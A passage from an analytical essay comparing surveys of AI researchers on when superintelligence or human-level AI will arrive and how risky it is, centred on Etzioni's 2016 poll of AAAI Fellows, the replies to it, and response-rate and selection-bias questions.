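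People who answer a survey don't necessarily approve of it. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in a 2023 survey and later regretted it because he thought the questions about extinction encouraged baseless speculation.

### A survey with a different message and fewer replies

Critics of the extinction figures can now cite a large survey of their own. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports answers that 4,260 researchers gave in the summer of 2024. When the team at University College London (UCL) asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk. Ananya Karanam, who sorted most of these answers, calls the results a clear corrective to media hype.

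Anyone who dismisses the 2023 survey for its response rate has more reason to dismiss this one. O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL emailed 99,516 people and offered no payment. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started. About 5% finished, and the analysed answers come from about 4% of those emailed. AI Impacts compares that 4% with its own 15%, which is a little unfair because the 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question. Counting only people who reached the end, the rates are 14% for AI Impacts and 5% for UCL. The UCL team accepts that its respondents probably selected themselves to some extent.

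The two surveys don't contradict each other. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about criminals using AI, which is already happening. AI Impacts' respondents were more likely to call misinformation a serious concern than any other scenario on its list.

The UCL answers help the critics in another way, because doubts about AGI went with less worry about catastrophe. About half of the respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or the control of AI as their main worry, against 1% of those who didn't. If doubters also avoid surveys about HLMI, as Dreyfus did, the risk figures from those surveys will be too high, though the UCL data don't show how often doubters avoid them.

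Smaller surveys have the same problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) drew on responses from 111 experts, with an estimated response rate of 10%, and warns that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Separating the academics, industry researchers and safety researchers helps a little, but doesn't correct for selection within each group.

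A better test would be to pick some of the non-respondents at random and pay them enough that nearly all of them answer. Lilly proposed something similar, a smaller sample with payments of $100. Grace replied that AI Impacts had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, fewer people answered. The *FAQ* nevertheless lists much higher payments as one way AI Impacts could still measure the bias. For TOP100, it is too late to find out what the other 71 would have answered in 2013.

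## Etzioni's rival poll and the replies to it

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, put his own question to a different set of senior researchers and did not try to find out what the missing 71 thought. He published the answers in September 2016 in an MIT Technology Review article called *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He attributed a run of alarming headlines about killer AI largely to Bostrom's book. He wrote that estimating risks is a job for people who work with data, whereas Bostrom is a philosopher, so he looked at the data in the book.

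Etzioni complained that Bostrom gave neither the response rates nor the wording of the questions, and that Bostrom didn't account for relying on data collected in Greece. He didn't complain that AGI enthusiasts dominated the pool or that most of the hundred most cited authors in the field (TOP100) never replied. He named only the philosophy conference in Thessaloniki and the Greek association, so his readers weren't told that Bostrom had also polled TOP100.

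### The Greek data and the missing details

Only EETN had a Greek membership, and it supplied 26 of the 170 replies. The PT-AI group had merely met in Greece for a conference.

Even if PT-AI and EETN both count as Greek groups, leaving them out changes almost nothing. The joint median for the other two groups, AGI and TOP100, is still 2040. At least half of all the dated answers fall in 2040 or earlier, but at most half of those from PT-AI and EETN do, because their medians are 2048 and 2050. At least half of the AGI and TOP100 answers must therefore fall in 2040 or earlier, and neither group has more than half its answers before 2040. The mean probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome rises from 31% to 32%. If anything, the Greek groups were closer to Etzioni's view, since both gave later dates than the pool.

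Etzioni's complaint about missing details is mostly wrong too. Müller and Bostrom printed the response rates and the whole questionnaire in their paper, which Etzioni doesn't mention. He was writing about Bostrom's book, but Bostrom quotes the definition of HLMI there, along with the assumption that science continues without major disruption. AI Impacts credits the book for a table that includes the response rates, so Bostrom probably gave those there as well.

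### The question he put to the Fellows

In early March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent Etzioni's anonymous survey to 193 of its Fellows. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* explains that Fellows are researchers whom the association has honoured for significant contributions, usually sustained over at least ten years. The survey's only question was when we will achieve superintelligence. It quoted Bostrom's definition of the term, a mind that far outdoes the cleverest people at nearly everything, from doing science to getting on with others. Eighty Fellows replied within about a week, a response rate of 41%.

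| Answer | Share of replies | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Forty-four respondents to Etzioni's poll chose to give their names, including the deep learning pioneer Geoff Hinton, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig of Google.

Etzioni's sample was in some ways better than Müller and Bostrom's. It had no contingent from an AGI conference, it was a single group, so no pooling was needed, and its response rate was higher than TOP100's. But the question named Bostrom and his book, much as Müller and Bostrom's own invitation had, and at least one Fellow had strong feelings about him, calling him "a professional scare monger".

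The bigger weakness is the list of answers. "In more than 25 years" has no upper limit, so a Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 and one who expected it in 2500 had to choose the same answer. One respondent commented that it would take "way, way, way more than 25 years", most likely centuries, but that it would happen eventually. The results don't show how many of the other 53 agreed. The median answer was later than 2041, but it could have been 2050 or 2300.

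Etzioni admitted that surveys have limited scientific value and are very sensitive to wording and to the choice of respondents. He defended his own poll by saying that Bostrom had used surveys too.

### From a distant date to no danger

Etzioni argues that the Fellows are leading researchers, so theirs is the opinion to ask for. Of those who replied, 92.5% expected superintelligence in more than 25 years or never, so he infers that it is "beyond the foreseeable horizon". His conclusion, given in the headline and subtitle, is that the experts don't think AI threatens humanity.

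Etzioni doesn't take that last step in the article itself. He concludes only that the data don't support predictions that superintelligence is on the foreseeable horizon, and he lists its potential risk among the valid concerns about AI. Editors often write headlines, so the boldest claim may not have been his.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in MIT Technology Review on 2 November 2016. Russell was one of the 54 Fellows who had ticked "more than 25 years". He was also worried about superintelligence, although the headline of the article that included his answer said experts like him were not.

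Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Bostrom had also polled leading researchers and, unlike Etzioni, had asked them about danger. They reported that more than half of the TOP100 respondents gave at least a 15% chance that HLMI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. This is a useful addition to Müller and Bostrom's paper, which gives only the mean. But only 29 of the hundred answered, which Dafoe and Russell don't mention, so "more than half" could be as few as 15 people. Their figure also includes outcomes that are "on balance bad", which is much milder than a threat to humanity.

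Their argument about the horizon was stronger. Most of the harm from climate change may also be more than 25 years away, and few people would call that a reason to ignore it. Bostrom thought his survey's dates were too early, and wrote that his argument didn't depend on a breakthrough being close. So an expert can tick "more than 25 years" and still think the danger is serious enough to work on now, as Russell did. A distant date might still be a reason to put other problems first, but Etzioni didn't ask the Fellows about priorities either.

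Dafoe and Russell also cited Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than a day later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. They chose this example because Rutherford turned out to be wrong, but many confident dismissals turn out to be right.

They also answered Etzioni's remark that gloomy predictions often overlook benefits such as fewer medical errors. They wrote that a nuclear engineer who studies meltdowns isn't overlooking cheap electricity, and that Bostrom expects enormous benefits if people manage to control superintelligence.

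They overreached in much the same way as Etzioni when they said his headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. A respondent could choose "more than 25 years" while thinking only that superintelligence will probably come.

MIT Technology Review printed Etzioni's response below their article. He apologised for quoting the Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said Bostrom had already accepted an apology by email. He was pleased that all three of them opposed personal attacks, wanted claims about AI risk to rest on data and thought the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He added that they differed on many details and that time would tell. He didn't address Russell's vote or the objection that the poll had no question about danger.

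The bioethics news site BioEdge also presented Etzioni's interpretation as the Fellows' own view. Its article *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reported that about 92% of those surveyed thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. The 92% included Russell, and the survey had not asked the Fellows about a foreseeable horizon.

### How Bostrom's respondents would have answered

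Dafoe and Russell called the two sets of results entirely consistent. The medians from Müller and Bostrom's survey are enough for a rough check.

In Etzioni's March 2016 poll, "more than 25 years" was the right answer for anyone who thought superintelligence would probably come, but probably not before March 2041. A researcher who held all of TOP100's median views would give HLMI a 10% chance by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050, and would give superintelligence a 5% chance within two years of HLMI and a 50% chance within thirty. If HLMI arrived in exactly 2050, superintelligence would reach a 50% chance by 2080. Linear interpolation between the researcher's estimates gives superintelligence about an 8% chance by 2041, so this researcher wouldn't tick either of the earlier boxes.

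The same is true of the enthusiasts in the AGI group. Their medians were a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040, with a 15% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI and a 90% chance within thirty. By the same method, the chance of superintelligence by 2041 is a little over 20%. The method is crude because it combines medians from separate questions as if they were one person's opinions, but both figures are so far below 50% that a better method would be unlikely to change the answer.

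So a typical member of the group that critics consider most biased would have ticked the same box as most of the Fellows. Etzioni's poll therefore can't be evidence that Bostrom's respondents expected superintelligence unusually soon, because with those four boxes, a poll of AGI researchers would have given much the same answer on timing.

### The quarter who said "never"

The respondents to the two polls may really disagree about whether superintelligence will ever come. A quarter of the Fellows who replied said it never would. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, only 7 of the 170 respondents (4%) said that HLMI would never have a 50% chance of existing.

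Part of that gap comes from differences in the questions. HLMI only has to do most jobs as well as a typical person, while Etzioni's Fellows had to imagine a machine wiser and more socially skilled than the best humans. Someone could easily expect HLMI but not superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely superintelligence was within thirty years of HLMI, and didn't offer "never" as an answer. TOP100's median of 50% is consistent with many respondents doubting that it would ever follow.

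Müller and Bostrom also published the "never" count only for the four groups together. If all seven people who gave that answer were in TOP100, they would make up 24% of its 29 respondents, almost exactly the Fellows' share. If none were, the share would be zero. The raw data would show how many of the seven were in TOP100.

If the difference is real, the forms may help to explain it. On Etzioni's, a Fellow who thought the whole idea was nonsense could say so by ticking one box. Müller and Bostrom's made doubters answer as if HLMI would exist, as Ziemke complained, and Dreyfus refused to fill it in. He might well have ticked "never" on Etzioni's. Etzioni probably did better at including people like Dreyfus, though he never made this argument for his poll.

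### The Fellows who didn't reply

Non-response affects Etzioni's poll too, since 113 of the 193 Fellows did not reply. The 74 who answered "more than 25 years" or "never" make up 92.5% of the replies but 38% of all the Fellows. Depending on how many of the non-respondents agreed with them, the share among all the Fellows could be anywhere from 38% to 97%. A critic who rejects TOP100's results only because the worst-case bounds are wide has to reject Etzioni's too.

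But the low end isn't believable. If only half of all the Fellows held that view, that half must have been about twelve times as likely to reply as the other half. The poll is good evidence that most Fellows didn't expect superintelligence by 2041.

The share of Fellows who would say "never" is much less certain. It could be anywhere from 10% to 69%, depending on how those who didn't reply would have answered. If Fellows who thought "never" were one and a half times as likely to reply as the rest, perhaps because they wanted to contradict Bostrom, their true share would be about 18%. If they were less likely to reply by the same factor, perhaps because they thought the question was silly, it would be about 33%. In either case, a sizeable minority of very accomplished researchers thought superintelligence would never happen, and Müller and Bostrom's pooled figures barely reflect that view.

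### Too early for the experts, or too early for the facts?

Critics who call Müller and Bostrom's dates too early may mean that most experts expected HLMI later, or that HLMI will actually arrive later. Objections to the sample bear on what experts expected. A survey could badly misrepresent expert opinion and still give a more accurate date than the experts would.

The 2016 survey of machine learning authors gives the critics some support on when experts expected HLMI. Its 2061 date combined answers to differently worded questions. For the wording most like Müller and Bostrom's, AI Impacts gives a median of 2057 for a 50% chance of HLMI, compared with medians of 2035 to 2050 in earlier surveys. The 2016 survey's stricter definition of HLMI may still explain some of that gap. Etzioni's poll doesn't help here because he didn't ask about HLMI or collect dates.

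Recent experience is evidence against the separate claim that the dates were too early. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

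The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of those problems. Todd had been more bullish than most, but he also expected much slower progress than occurred. He had forecast that models would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and they reached 94% by September. Etzioni had noted in his article that programs at the time failed to score above 60% on science tests for thirteen-year-olds.

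This doesn't show that the 2040 date is right. Todd scored short-range forecasts, mostly about benchmarks and revenue, from a period when progress was unusually fast. He didn't score either of the older polls. Forecasters also did well on some things, such as expecting AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Still, his results make it risky to assume a forecast is wrong because it is earlier than most AI researchers' forecasts.

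The ten-year window in Etzioni's poll closed in March 2026. No publicly known system was by then smarter than the best humans in practically every field, so the Fellows, none of whom had chosen that window, were right. It was an easy prediction, though, since most of Müller and Bostrom's respondents wouldn't have chosen it either. The next window closes in 2041. If superintelligence arrives before then, 74 of the 80 Fellows, including Russell, will have been wrong.

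Etzioni later wrote about warning signs that AGI is coming soon, instead of dates. According to *new article from oren etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, these signs included fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, machines that formulate their own learning problems, and success on limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human. He thought a machine would pass the full test too late for that to serve as a warning. The post's author replied that by the time self-driving cars and AI doctors are in practical use, people will already have had to solve limited versions of the safety problem, though whether those solutions would work for AGI is a separate debate.
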